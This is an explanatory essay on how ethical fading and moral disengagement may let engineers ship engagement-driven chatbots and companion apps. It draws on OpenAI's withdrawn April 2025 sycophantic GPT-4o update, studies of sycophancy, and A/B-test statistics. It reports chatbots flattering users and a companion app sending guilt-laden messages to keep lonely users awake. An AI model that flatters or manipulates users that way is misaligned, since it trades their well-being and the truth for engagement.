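# Ethical fading and moral disengagement among engineers building engagement-driven AI

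## How engagement-driven AI products are built and what harm their makers can foresee

Makers of engagement-driven AI products tune them so that people use them more. Recommendation feeds on social media are the familiar example. Newer ones are general chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and companion apps, which simulate a friend or partner. The companies earn money from advertising or subscriptions, so more use usually means more revenue. Some users come to harm, and the people who build the products often have reason to expect it. Ethical fading and moral disengagement are two of the explanations organisational psychologists give for how people with ordinary consciences take part in such work. Judging those explanations requires knowing the routine of a product team, meaning the engineers, researchers, designers and managers who decide what a product does and when it ships.

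### Feeds and chatbots

A feed works by prediction. When a user opens the app, software gathers posts or videos the user might see, and a model trained on past behaviour estimates, for each one, how likely the user is to click and how long the user would watch. The system turns the estimates into a score, in the simplest case

score = a × (probability of a click) + b × (expected seconds of viewing),

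and puts the highest scores at the top. Real feeds use more terms than this, but in all of them people on the product team choose the weights. The score takes no account of whether the user is glad of the hour afterwards unless someone adds a term for that.

Engagement shapes a chatbot through training and selection rather than through the sorting of posts. In training, the company collects user ratings, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down, and adjusts the model to give more of the kinds of answers people liked. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. It can therefore produce sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their own good. In selection, the company builds several versions of the model and prefers the one that users come back to.

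Engagement metrics measure how much people use a product, such as how many use it each day, how long they spend on it and how often they return. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, had OpenAI start tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use in early 2023, while colleagues asked why it would matter whether people used the product. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure at the company. That October, a memo to staff set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

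### How a release reaches users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, but withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. The case shows the order of the steps in building an engagement-driven product. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reconstructed those steps for a newspaper investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

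Engineers began by making many candidate versions of the model, each with a slightly different training recipe, hoping to improve its science, coding and intuition. At this stage, the technical staff decide what goes into the recipe, including how much weight to give user ratings.

The company next ran offline evaluations, which are tests done before any user sees the model. Only the handful of candidates with the highest scores on intelligence and safety went further, so the people who wrote the tests had the influence at this stage. A harm that no test covered could not eliminate a candidate. OpenAI later conceded, in a passage quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, that it had no specific deployment evaluation for sycophancy.

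The remaining candidates went into an A/B test, which gives two versions of a product to random groups of users and compares their behaviour. According to the newsletter Interconnects, OpenAI's A/B tests measure engagement time and thumbs up or down. Users preferred one candidate and were more likely to return to it daily, so the product managers had a clear favourite and a figure to support it.

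After that, Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried the favoured version and gave its opinion, a step staff call a "vibe check". The team objected in April, but the launch went ahead. Turley oversaw the update, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not say who made the final decision.

To make harm count in this sequence, a company can add a guardrail metric, which is a measure of harm. A change that worsens this measure can't ship, however much it increases engagement. The company can also add tests earlier in the sequence. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would include emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies in its standard safety testing of future models.

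### What OpenAI knew about harm

Harm to users is foreseeable if a competent team could have expected it from what the team knew when it made its decision. OpenAI had early notice of such harm. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, the companion app Replika ran on OpenAI's technology, and many of its users fell in love with their companions. When Replika began to charge for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal tendencies. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She had tried the company's model on questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. Some colleagues shared her worry, while others argued that adults should be free to do as they wanted.

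Krueger and her colleagues knew what kind of harm to expect, but not how often it happened. OpenAI did not study its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT until autumn 2024, when its safety researchers joined a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. They ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations, looking for emotional cues such as pet names or requests for support, and collected 4,076 survey responses from users. Even among some 6,000 heavy users of the voice feature, most rarely or never set off most of the classifiers. The cues were concentrated in about a tenth of these users, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

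The same researchers also ran a trial, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), in which participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of 2,539 recruits, 981 finished. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic (compulsive) use. The people who spent the most time with the chatbot had the worst results on all four measures. The link was modest. The correlation between time spent and change in socialising was −0.22, so time accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change.

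This does not show that heavy use caused the harm. The researchers randomised the type of chatbot and the topic, but participants chose how long to continue past the five minutes. Average use was 5.32 minutes a day, and the highest was 27.65. Heavy and light users therefore differed from the start, and those who began the month with less social contact used the chatbot slightly more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for starting levels, but this does not account for events during the month, such as a break-up, which could make a person both lonelier and readier to talk to a chatbot. No group went without AI, so the small average fall in loneliness over the month could have come from ChatGPT or from the season.

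The trial gives firmer evidence that design affects how much people use a product. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 4.35 for text. The effect on well-being is less clear. Fang and colleagues reported somewhat better outcomes for voice after adjusting for time, though the advantage faded among heavy users. But the design had also altered the time people spent, which makes the adjusted comparison hard to interpret. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarizes the trial as finding no significant effect of the assigned conditions.

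The only estimates for the most serious cases come from OpenAI itself. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, with some overlap between the groups. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. OpenAI warned that detecting such rare conversations produces false positives and that its figures might change materially. The figures also include many people who would be in distress without ChatGPT. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new prevalence figures.

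Clinical evidence on whether chatbots cause psychiatric harm is limited but growing. Dolan (2026) reports in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* that a review of health records at one large medical centre linked chatbots to worsening psychotic symptoms in a small fraction of mental health patients. People in their first episode of psychosis made up 61% of those cases.

When rates are this low, the A/B tests run before a release can miss an increase in harm. Suppose a test gives each of two versions to 100,000 people, and the new version raises the rate of possible psychosis or mania by a fifth, from 0.07% to 0.084%. The test would find about 84 such users in one group and 70 in the other, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance in roughly one test in four. If the new version also raised the share of people who return from 50% to 51%, the test would almost certainly detect it.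 A team could therefore read its results honestly, see the gain and miss the harm. If the team then shipped the new version to 800 million people, about 112,000 more users a week would show signs of possible psychosis or mania.

### Experiments on sycophancy

Product teams can make a chatbot more or less sycophantic, so researchers can randomly assign people to different versions. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. After one eight-turn conversation, the sycophantic group felt about 25% more "in the right" and was about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. People nonetheless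 trusted the sycophantic version more and were more inclined to use it again.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who discussed personal matters with a sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used a neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. In a separate test, 500 participants tried three unlabelled chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one rather than the neutral or challenging one, mostly because they felt it understood them best and found it easy to talk to.

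The economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) report contrary evidence in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They asked 1,500 people which way they were leaning on decisions such as how to invest or how much to give away, then had some of them consult a chatbot. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet chatbot users who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people without a chatbot, apparently because they learned from the advice and discounted the flattery. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite. Prompting the chatbot to be more sycophantic weakened the effect, and users found that version less useful and less enjoyable.

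These results conflict less than they seem to. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a more candid one, while Conlon and Schwardmann also compared a typical chatbot with none, so flattering advice may be worse than candid advice but still better than no advice. People are also more likely to justify themselves when discussing a quarrel with a friend than an investment problem. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already flatter about as much as users like. If they are right, a team that follows its engagement metrics has reason to keep the current level of flattery but little reason to increase it.

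### The case for the companies

People also return to products because they find them useful. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) argues that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that it tracks return rates because they show that the product is worth coming back to. OpenAI's usage data offer limited support for this argument. *How people are using ChatGPT* (September 2025) found that most conversations concern everyday tasks, and *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people bring it a wider range of tasks over time. However, return rates don't distinguish satisfied users from dependent ones, which weakens the argument.

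Some independent evidence also favours the companies. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long randomised study of chatbots adjusted to seek a relationship with the user. The chatbots lifted mood only temporarily and had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. A review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), cites experiments in which AI companions relieved loneliness about as well as a conversation with a human stranger, though in another study daily texting with a human peer worked better. By contrast, *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a survey of 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI, 439 of whom were surveyed again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being through reduced contact with people. The study was observational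 and lost more than half its sample, so, much like the OpenAI and MIT work, it is limited as evidence of cause.

Researchers have had a similar argument about social media for years, and they still dispute its average effect on mental health. The effect is hard to measure partly because lonely people use the platforms more and may become lonelier as they do. In their review of earlier work, Fang and colleagues describe loneliness as both a cause and an effect of problematic internet use. Companies can fairly say that nobody has shown their products to be bad for the average user, but an average effect near zero is compatible with serious harm to one user in a thousand. For ChatGPT, that would be as many people as live in a large city.

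### Why teams might ship anyway

Ethical fading occurs when people stop noticing the moral side of a decision, so that a launch looks like a purely business or technical choice. Moral disengagement is the use of justifications, such as the thought that adults can look after themselves, that let people act against their own standards without blaming themselves. Diffusion of responsibility occurs when each person feels less duty to act because many others could, as they could at every step of a release. Moral licensing is the proposed tendency to allow oneself a worse act after a good one, such as feeling easier about a risky launch after months of safety work. The rival explanation is that engineers see the harm but lack the power to stop it.

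## Ethical fading: how the moral side of a decision drops out of view

*Ethical Fading* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 2004) argues that many people who act badly at work never weigh profit against principle, because they don't notice that a principle is involved. They answer what looks to them like a business, legal or technical question, and still think of themselves as decent. When accounting scandals brought down Enron and WorldCom, the press looked instead for failed regulation, bad incentives and a few dishonest people, as *The Social Psychology of Ordinary Ethical Failures* (Bazerman and Banaji, 2004) recounts.

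The process starts when a cue in the surroundings, such as a sales target, prompts self-deception, by which Tenbrunsel and Messick mean being unaware of how one arrived at a judgement. Self-deception then makes a person less likely to adopt an ethical frame, and the frame determines which considerations they treat as relevant. A product manager who treats "Should we ship the version people return to?" as a question about retention will look to retention figures for the answer. The same manager, asked over dinner whether it is right to flatter a lonely person into coming back, might answer differently even though their values haven't changed.

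Ethical fading is related to bounded ethicality, a term Chugh, Bazerman and Banaji introduced in 2005 for the systematic, predictable ways people depart from their own values without realising it. For instance, people dividing a scarce resource tend to take more than others think they deserve without noticing. The term is modelled on Herbert Simon's bounded rationality, the idea that limits on human thinking produce regular errors of judgement. In *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations*, Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman (2019) treat fading as central to explaining bounded ethicality.

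### What makes self-deception easy

Tenbrunsel and Messick named four "enablers" of self-deception: euphemism, the slippery slope, errors about causation, and the limits of one's own perspective.

Euphemism replaces a word that would trouble people with one that doesn't. Accounting becomes "aggressive" rather than illegal, layoffs become "right-sizing", and dead civilians become "collateral damage". Tenbrunsel and Messick accept that people need metaphors to simplify a complicated world, and object only when the words hide what is happening to someone. The evidence that wording matters is decent. Rees and colleagues describe experiments in which people played a game less generously when it was called "Wall Street" than when it was called "community", although the payoffs were identical. Stanley and Neck (2025) report in *Euphemism as a Powerful Framing Device That Influences Moral Judgments*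 that euphemism affects how observers judge wrongdoing and how they want to punish it. Because this finding concerns observers rather than wrongdoers, it does not by itself show that euphemism blinds the speaker.

In real organisations, a euphemism can also be convenient for people who have a fair idea of what it covers. *Euphemisms and Ethics*, a study of the sexual abuse scandal at Penn State University, found that staff used coded language to report an assault up the chain of command. The university's leaders then acted on an innocuous reading that was plainly false. Product teams use milder terms, which can hide differences between users even if nobody chose them for that purpose. "Retention", for example, covers both a user who is learning Spanish and a user who can't stop talking to a companion at four in the morning.

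The slippery slope works through repetition and small steps. Repeated exposure to a doubtful practice weakens self-reproach until the practice becomes routine. And if each step differs only slightly from the last, no decision looks like a breach to a person who compares it only with the previous one. A team might raise the weight on user ratings a little in each release. Each release would look like the one before, and the team would see how far it had moved only if it compared the product with the version from two years earlier.

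Errors about causation let people blame a harm on something other than their own conduct. Tenbrunsel and Messick write that people tend to blame individuals and overlook the system around them, and that self-interest leads people to see others' behaviour as what could have been different. They add that people judge omissions more leniently than acts. A chatbot company can easily treat a user's illness as the whole cause of the user's crisis. OpenAI did not write a test for sycophancy before its April 2025 update, and such an omission feels different from deliberately building a flattering model, even where the result for the user is the same.

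People find it harder to see past their own position, because they start from their own experience even when they sincerely try to imagine someone else's. In the opinion article *Stumbling into bad behavior*, Bazerman and Tenbrunsel describe an experiment in which students estimated the value of a fictitious company. They all read the same information, but some played the buyer or the seller and others played an auditor advising one side. The sellers' auditors gave estimates 30% higher on average than the buyers' auditors did. The results were similar for working auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms. Professional training in objectivity therefore doesn't remove the bias, and engineers who trust themselves to read their own test results neutrally may have it too.

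### The slippery-slope experiment and the Gino case

Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman published the best-known experiment on the slippery slope in 2009. *Ethical Breakdowns* (Bazerman and Tenbrunsel, 2011) describes the design. Participants played auditors who approved or rejected other people's estimates of the money in a jar. An auditor earned a percentage of the jar's contents for each approval but paid a $5 fine if caught approving an exaggerated estimate. Over 16 rounds, the estimates rose either gradually or abruptly to the same suspiciously high figure. Auditors were twice as likely to approve the high final estimates after a gradual rise as after an abrupt one.

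Bazerman and Tenbrunsel conclude that the gradual change kept the auditors from noticing the dishonesty. That may be true, but the auditors also made money by approving the estimates. Some may have noticed the dishonesty and thought a slow rise would be easier to defend if they were caught. Others may have reasonably revised their idea of how much a jar holds.

There is a more basic worry about the data. In 2023 the bloggers of Data Colada reported evidence of suspected fraud in four studies that Gino had co-written. Behavioral Scientist's *Harvard Professor Under Scrutiny for Alleged Data Fraud* lists the studies, which come from papers published between 2012 and 2020. Bazerman also co-wrote the 2012 paper, on signing a form at the top, which the journal had already retracted in 2021. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025, its first such action against any professor, according to GBH's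 *Harvard professor sees academic scandal as a wake up call* (2025). Gino disputes the finding of misconduct and sued Harvard and the bloggers for $25 million.

The 2009 slippery-slope paper is not one of the four. It has an entry in Many Co-Authors, a project in which Gino's collaborators record who collected the data for their joint papers. Neither fact clears the paper, and its retraction status is unconfirmed, so it is best to put little weight on the result and check the journal's record before citing it.

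A study that did not involve Gino suggests something similar. In *The Slippery Slope* (2015), Welsh, Ordóñez, Snyder and Christian reported that people moved on to larger transgressions when the opportunities grew gradually. They attributed this to moral disengagement, though, which means that their participants were finding excuses for their behavior and so had probably noticed that it needed excusing.

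### Before, during and after a decision

*The Ethical Mirage*, a 2010 paper by Tenbrunsel, Diekmann, Wade-Benzoni and Bazerman, added a time dimension to the idea of ethical fading. As Rees and colleagues summarise the model, people predicting their own conduct think about how they would like to be (the "should self"). When the moment comes, they think about what is practical and what they want (the "want self"). Afterwards they go back to thinking as the should self, and remember their conduct as closer to their values than it was. Tenbrunsel told Notre Dame News that it was therefore no surprise that most people wrongly believe they are more ethical than most of their peers.

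If this is right, a product team that writes a statement of principles in a quiet month honestly expects to follow it, but the statement is a poor guide to what the same people will do in launch week. This also affects how much to trust what employees later tell journalists and courts, because an engineer who recalls having been uneasy may be remembering accurately or may have added the unease in hindsight.

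Rees and colleagues reviewed negotiation research for conditions that might bring on ethical fading, and several of them are familiar from product launches. Negotiators misrepresented their position more often when they could win $100 than when they could win $1. People who saw winning as the aim used more unethical tactics. In an experiment by Kern and Chugh, people facing a loss were more likely to lie and to seek insider information than people facing an equal gain, but only under time pressure. This is one of the more telling results, because people who lie after coldly calculating that it would benefit them should still lie when given a few more minutes to think.

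People with more power over someone else generally kept more for themselves. But those with all the power gave more than those with 90% of it, because the other person's complete helplessness made them feel responsible. A user who can close the app at any time doesn't look helpless, whatever their actual state.

### The sanctions experiment

The main experimental support for the idea of a frame predates the 2004 theory. *Sanctioning systems, decision frames, and cooperation* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 1999) reports three studies of how monitoring and penalties affect cooperation. As Bazerman and Tenbrunsel later described the set-up, participants played a manufacturer in an industry that emitted toxic gas. Under pressure from environmentalists, the manufacturers had voluntarily agreed to run costly equipment that limited emissions. The researchers told some participants they would face a modest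 fine for breaking the agreement and told others they would face no fine.

In Tenbrunsel and Messick's first two studies, participants facing a weak sanction cooperated less than those facing none, although simple economics predicts that a fine will reduce cheating. Most participants called the choice an ethical decision when there was no sanctioning system, but a business decision when there was one. Those who saw it as ethical cooperated significantly more.

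Tenbrunsel and Messick distinguished two effects of a penalty. The signalling effect is how the penalty influences what kind of decision people think they are making. The processing effect is how they then weigh the penalty, given that frame. The size of the fine matters little to someone who is thinking about keeping a promise, but someone who is thinking about cost compares the fine with the cost of running the equipment, so a small fine won't deter them.

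The result has two weaknesses as evidence of fading. The researchers randomly assigned the sanction but not the frame, so some participants may have decided to cheat first and then called it a business decision because that sounded better. A fine may also have suggested that other manufacturers were expected to cheat, which would give even a morally alert person less reason to bear the cost alone.

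A later experiment supports part of the account. Sooy (2016), in *How The Prospect of Fault Influences Managers' Compliance*, gave 480 experienced participants one of two cases, either the pollution problem adapted from the 1999 study or a choice about disclosing bad news to investors before a share offering. Sooy varied whether the possible sanction was weak or strong, whether it fell on the manager or the firm, and whether whoever was punished had to admit fault. When the penalty fell on managers personally, having to admit fault made them more likely to see compliance as an ethical choice. People who saw it that way complied more often and went further beyond the minimum. Higher perceived costs also went with more compliance, so ordinary deterrence played a part too. Because every participant faced a possible sanction, the study did not repeat the surprising comparison between a small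 fine and none.

The finding is relevant to whether product teams should treat harm as a limit, as a guardrail metric does, or as something to weigh against gains. Suppose a company deducts a few points from a launch score for each increase in complaints about dependence. A team with a large enough gain in daily users can offset the deduction. The 1999 result suggests that a small penalty could be worse than none, because it could teach people that dependence is something they can trade for growth. Nobody has tested this in an AI company, and the laboratory setting was quite different.

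### The Ford Pinto

Bazerman and Tenbrunsel's leading case of fading is the Ford Pinto, a small car sold in the 1970s that could leak fuel and catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind. Engineers found the danger in crash tests before production, but the assembly line was ready and Ford was under pressure from Volkswagen, and the company's leaders went ahead. Pinto fires killed or injured more than two dozen people before Ford issued a recall. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel say that Ford ran a cost-benefit analysis, which put dollar values on a redesign, lawsuits and lives, and found it cheaper to pay the lawsuits. They suspect that few if any of the executives thought they were making an unethical choice, because the executives saw it as purely a business decision.

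The legal scholar Gary Schwartz argued in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that Ford prepared the famous cost-benefit document for federal regulators, and that it dealt with fires after rollovers in American vehicles generally. If so, it can't show how anyone framed the decision about the Pinto's fuel tank. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel also quote an official who worked on the car and said that anyone telling Lee Iacocca, then an executive vice-president, about the flaw "would have been fired". People who keep quiet for fear of losing their jobs have seen the problem, so the quotation is better evidence for the rival explanation, powerlessness.

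Dennis Gioia's account is much closer to what the theory describes. Gioia, a former engineer who later became a professor of management, was Ford's recall coordinator in the early 1970s. *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (1992) describes his time in the job, when reports of burned Pintos reached his desk and he voted with his colleagues not to recall the car. He attributed this to working by scripts, learned routines for recognising a type of case and knowing what to do with it, and said his scripts had no ethical content. He handled a great many reports of failures, and looked for problems that occurred often or had a clear technical cause. The early Pinto reports showed neither, so he filed them with the ordinary ones.

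Gioia wrote that he would have argued for a recall before he joined Ford, and that after he left he taught his students that Ford had been obliged to recall the car. While he was there, he felt no strong obligation, and he remembered no strong ethical overtones to the case. His account fits the first two stages of the 2010 model very well but not the last, because he did not remember having acted well. It is one man's memory, written down well over a decade later, and he had a professional interest in how people think inside organisations. Still, he had little to gain by publishing it, and for a recall coordinator, admitting that he did not see the ethical problem is in some ways more embarrassing than saying he was overruled.

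Gioia's routine also shows that fading can occur without a euphemism or a selfish motive. The routine was a sensible way to find frequent faults among many reports, but it missed a rare and terrible one. An A/B test can miss rare, serious harms in the same way.

### How a metric can do the fading

Managers who set a numerical goal often don't foresee what people will do to meet it. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel cite Sears, the American retailer, which in the 1990s gave its car mechanics a sales goal of $147 an hour. The mechanics met it by overcharging and by repairing things that weren't broken. Presumably they knew what they were doing, so any ethical fading was among the managers who saw the sales figures. Some law firms tried to keep billing honest by introducing codes for hundreds of activities, but lawyers then had to guess which code applied and for how many minutes. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel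 note that such guesses tend to favour the guesser, so a lawyer can overcharge without intending to.

An A/B test leaves less room for guessing, but someone must decide how many users to include, and that decision settles which effects the test can show. The following example is illustrative and describes no company's actual test. Suppose half of a chatbot's users return each week and the team wants to know whether a new version raises the share to 51%. By convention, the team wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size if it is real, and 5% significance, meaning a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of users needed in each arm of the test is roughly

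n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates under the old and new versions, and 7.85 follows from the choice of 80% and 5%. For a rise from 50% to 51%, the answer is about 39,000.

Now suppose the new version also raises the rate of a serious harm, possible signs of psychosis or mania, by 30%. OpenAI's figure is 0.07% of weekly users, so the rate would rise to 0.091%. The same formula gives about 286,000 users per arm needed to detect this increase, more than seven times as many as before. The relative change is much larger than the change in return rate, but the absolute difference between the two harm rates is tiny, and the formula divides by its square.

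| | Return rate | Serious harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old version | 50% | 0.07% |
| New version | 51% | 0.091% |
| Users needed per arm | about 39,000 | about 286,000 |
| Expected count in an arm of 40,000 | 20,000 against 20,400 | 28 against 36 |
| Extra people among 800 million users | 8 million | 168,000 |

A team that sizes its test for the return rate will put about 40,000 people in each arm. It can expect 28 cases of the harm under the old version and 36 under the new one. If the versions were equally safe, a gap of eight or more in either direction would turn up about one time in three. A test of this size would detect the 30% rise less than one time in five. In roughly one test in seven, the more harmful version would show fewer cases than the safer one.

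The summary for the launch meeting might then read: "Return rate up one point, significant. Distress signals, no significant change." Both statements are true, but counts of 28 against 36 are compatible with anything from a fall of about a fifth to a doubling, and a busy reader will take "no significant change" to mean "no harm". Someone on the team may have worried about vulnerable users a month earlier. By the meeting, that worry has become a line in a table with a result that seems to settle it, and anyone who raises it again appears not to understand statistics.

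A company with 800 million weekly users has enough people for the larger test, whose two arms of 286,000 come to 572,000 people, or 0.07% of the total. Running the smaller test is a choice, though it may not feel like one, because people at the meeting will discuss the return rate and the standard calculation has already produced a sample size. A companion app with 200,000 users is too small for the larger test and has to look for harm in other ways, such as reading conversations or interviewing people who leave. The formula also makes harm look easier to detect than it is for both companies. It assumes that software identifies every case correctly, but false positives would raise the required numbers, and it doesn't account for harm that takes longer to develop than the test lasts.

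### Telling fading from knowing and not caring

An outsider can't tell from that arithmetic whether a given team missed the harm or was glad of a test too small to find it. The theory of fading has the same difficulty throughout. Rees and colleagues acknowledge this, proposing that fading might also explain findings that other researchers explained by intent. People lie more for $100 than for $1, either because the larger reward makes lying worthwhile or because it narrows their attention to themselves. The data fit both explanations, and Rees and colleagues write that the role of fading in these findings still needs confirming.

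Self-deception is part of the difficulty, because to hide something from oneself, a person must in some sense know that there is something to hide. Tenbrunsel and Messick acknowledge this paradox and say it is unclear whether the process is conscious. Rees and colleagues quote a trader on the returns of Bernard Madoff's fraudulent fund, which traders knew to be statistically impossible: "You'd stop yourself from wondering." They offer this as a case of the ethical aspect fading from awareness, but the quote fits at least as well with someone who noticed enough to know what to avoid looking into.

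Some evidence suggests that people can hold a belief that another part of their mind contradicts. *Always the hero to ourselves* (Moore, 2016) discusses experiments in which people listened to recorded voices and said whether each was their own. Their bodies could react to their own voice even when they denied hearing it, and they were more likely to deny it when they felt bad about themselves. These findings make self-deception less mysterious, but recognising a voice is very different from deciding whether to approve a product launch.

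A more practical test is to remind people of the moral side of a decision. The reminder should change what they do if that side had faded from view, but change little if they already knew and didn't care. Rees and colleagues accept the second prediction when they say that a negotiator who sees her conduct clearly will still have little motive to change it if unethical behaviour is expected of her. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel report an experiment that comes close to this test, though it looked at judgement rather than conduct. Some participants read about a drug company that raised the price of a cancer drug from $3 to $9 a pill. Others read about a company that sold the rights to a smaller firm, which then charged $15. People who read only one story were harsher on the company that raised the price itself, but people who read both thought selling the rights was less ethical. So people did care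 about what patients paid, but had overlooked it until they could compare the two cases.

Concealment is evidence against ethical fading, because an employee who moves a discussion off email or deletes a chart before a meeting has seen what is at stake. An employee who argues about the harm has seen it too. When Gretchen Krueger raised worries about harm at OpenAI, her colleagues answered that adults should be free to do as they wanted. That is a moral argument, whether or not it is a good one, and people who had lost sight of the moral question would not have needed to make it. If fading occurred, the harm should appear early in the record, perhaps in a research note, and then be missing from the documents people used to make the decision, with no sign that anyone removed it or argued that it didn't matter. Such an absence is weak evidence of fading, because people also stay silent when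 they are afraid or have been advised to.

Nobody appears to have measured ethical fading in engineers at an AI company, or in any engineers during a real launch decision. The experiments use students, hired participants and sometimes auditors. *Ethical Fading as Systemic Vulnerability* (Codreanu, 2026) proposes a framework for diagnosing fading at several levels of an organisation, but the framework comes from a review of theory. A direct measurement would not be hard to design, though finding a company that would allow it would be harder. A few days before a launch, a researcher could, without mentioning ethics, ask each team member to write down everything relevant to the decision, and count how many name a harm to users. Half the team would then read two neutral sentences about a known harm before voting. If fading is occurring, few people should mention the harm unprompted, and those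 who read the reminder should vote differently from the rest. For now, the closest thing to a first-hand record from someone trained as an engineer is Gioia's memory of his work at Ford.

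## Moral disengagement: how people excuse what they can see

The OpenAI staff who answered Gretchen Krueger by appealing to adults' freedom had seen the moral question, so ethical fading can't explain how they went on with their work. Moral disengagement, in which people justify an act to themselves and so escape self-blame, might explain it. The psychologist Albert Bandura developed the idea from 1973 on, at first to explain how people live with their own aggression, and he and others later applied it to companies.

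### Self-sanction and how people switch it off

Bandura held that when conscience works normally, people monitor their conduct, compare it with their standards, and approve of or reproach themselves accordingly. Bandura called the reproach a self-sanction, and expecting it usually keeps people from doing what they think is wrong. An engineer who believes it is wrong to exploit lonely people expects to feel bad about building a feature that does so, and that expectation is a reason to object or refuse.

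Bandura's main claim is that people apply their moral standards selectively, and a standard restrains them only when they apply it to the case at hand. An engineer can believe that exploitation is wrong, and behave scrupulously as a parent and neighbour, while holding that a particular feature isn't exploitation. In *Selective moral disengagement in the exercise of moral agency*, Bandura (2002) criticised psychologists for concentrating on how people reason about morality and neglecting how they behave. He pointed out that victims suffer regardless of how the wrongdoer justifies the act.

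In Bandura's scheme, people can switch off self-sanction at four points: the act itself, their own part in it, its effects, and the victim. They always start from a judgement of the form "A did B, and B is wrong", then move towards "B is not wrong" or "A is not responsible for B". Even a partial move, to "not so bad" or "not only my fault", makes the reproach milder.

Moral disengagement differs from ethical fading in that the person first makes a moral judgement, perhaps only for a moment, and then argues it away. In ethical fading, the decision looks technical, so the person never makes that judgement. If someone in a launch meeting asks about lonely users, people who have lost sight of the moral issue should be surprised by the question, while people who have disengaged should have an answer ready.

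### The eight mechanisms in a product team

Bandura listed eight mechanisms of moral disengagement. A hypothetical companion app illustrates how they might work. When a user says "good night," the app replies with a message meant to keep the user talking, such as a complaint that the companion will be lonely. The message lengthens late-night sessions, and someone on the team asks whether it is fair to people who need sleep. The engineers' replies that follow are also invented.

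Moral justification presents the act as serving a worthy end: "Some of these people have nobody else to talk to at midnight." Siekaczek, a manager who took part in the Siemens bribery scandal, justified it in the same way, saying "We did it for the company" and speaking of the thousands of jobs at risk. Some users of the companion app really do have nobody else, and justifications of this kind work because they usually contain some truth.

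Euphemistic labelling gives the act a harmless name, as in "It's a session-extension prompt." Tenbrunsel and Messick also put euphemism first in their list of things that make ethical fading easier. The same phrase may keep a new engineer from ever seeing the problem and may help the engineer who designed the message stop thinking about it. Bandura also noticed a grammatical version that leaves out who acted, as in "The prompt got added in March." Some later theorists have dropped euphemism from the list of mechanisms of moral disengagement and treat it as a symptom, a way of talking that supports other excuses.

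Advantageous comparison means excusing an act by comparing it with something worse. An engineer might say, "Video apps keep teenagers up until four. We send one message." Bandura thought advantageous comparison and moral justification were the most powerful mechanisms because they can create pride as well as remove guilt. An engineer who believes the app rescues people from worse apps may be proud of it.

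Two mechanisms let people minimize their own part in a harm. In displacement of responsibility, people treat what they did as someone else's responsibility, usually a superior's. An engineer might say, "Growth set the target and my manager approved the wording." Bandura observed that the ideal functionary feels a strong duty to do the job well but no responsibility for what the job does to others. In diffusion of responsibility, the act is spread over so many people that nobody's share seems to matter. An engineer might say, "I only wrote the timer."

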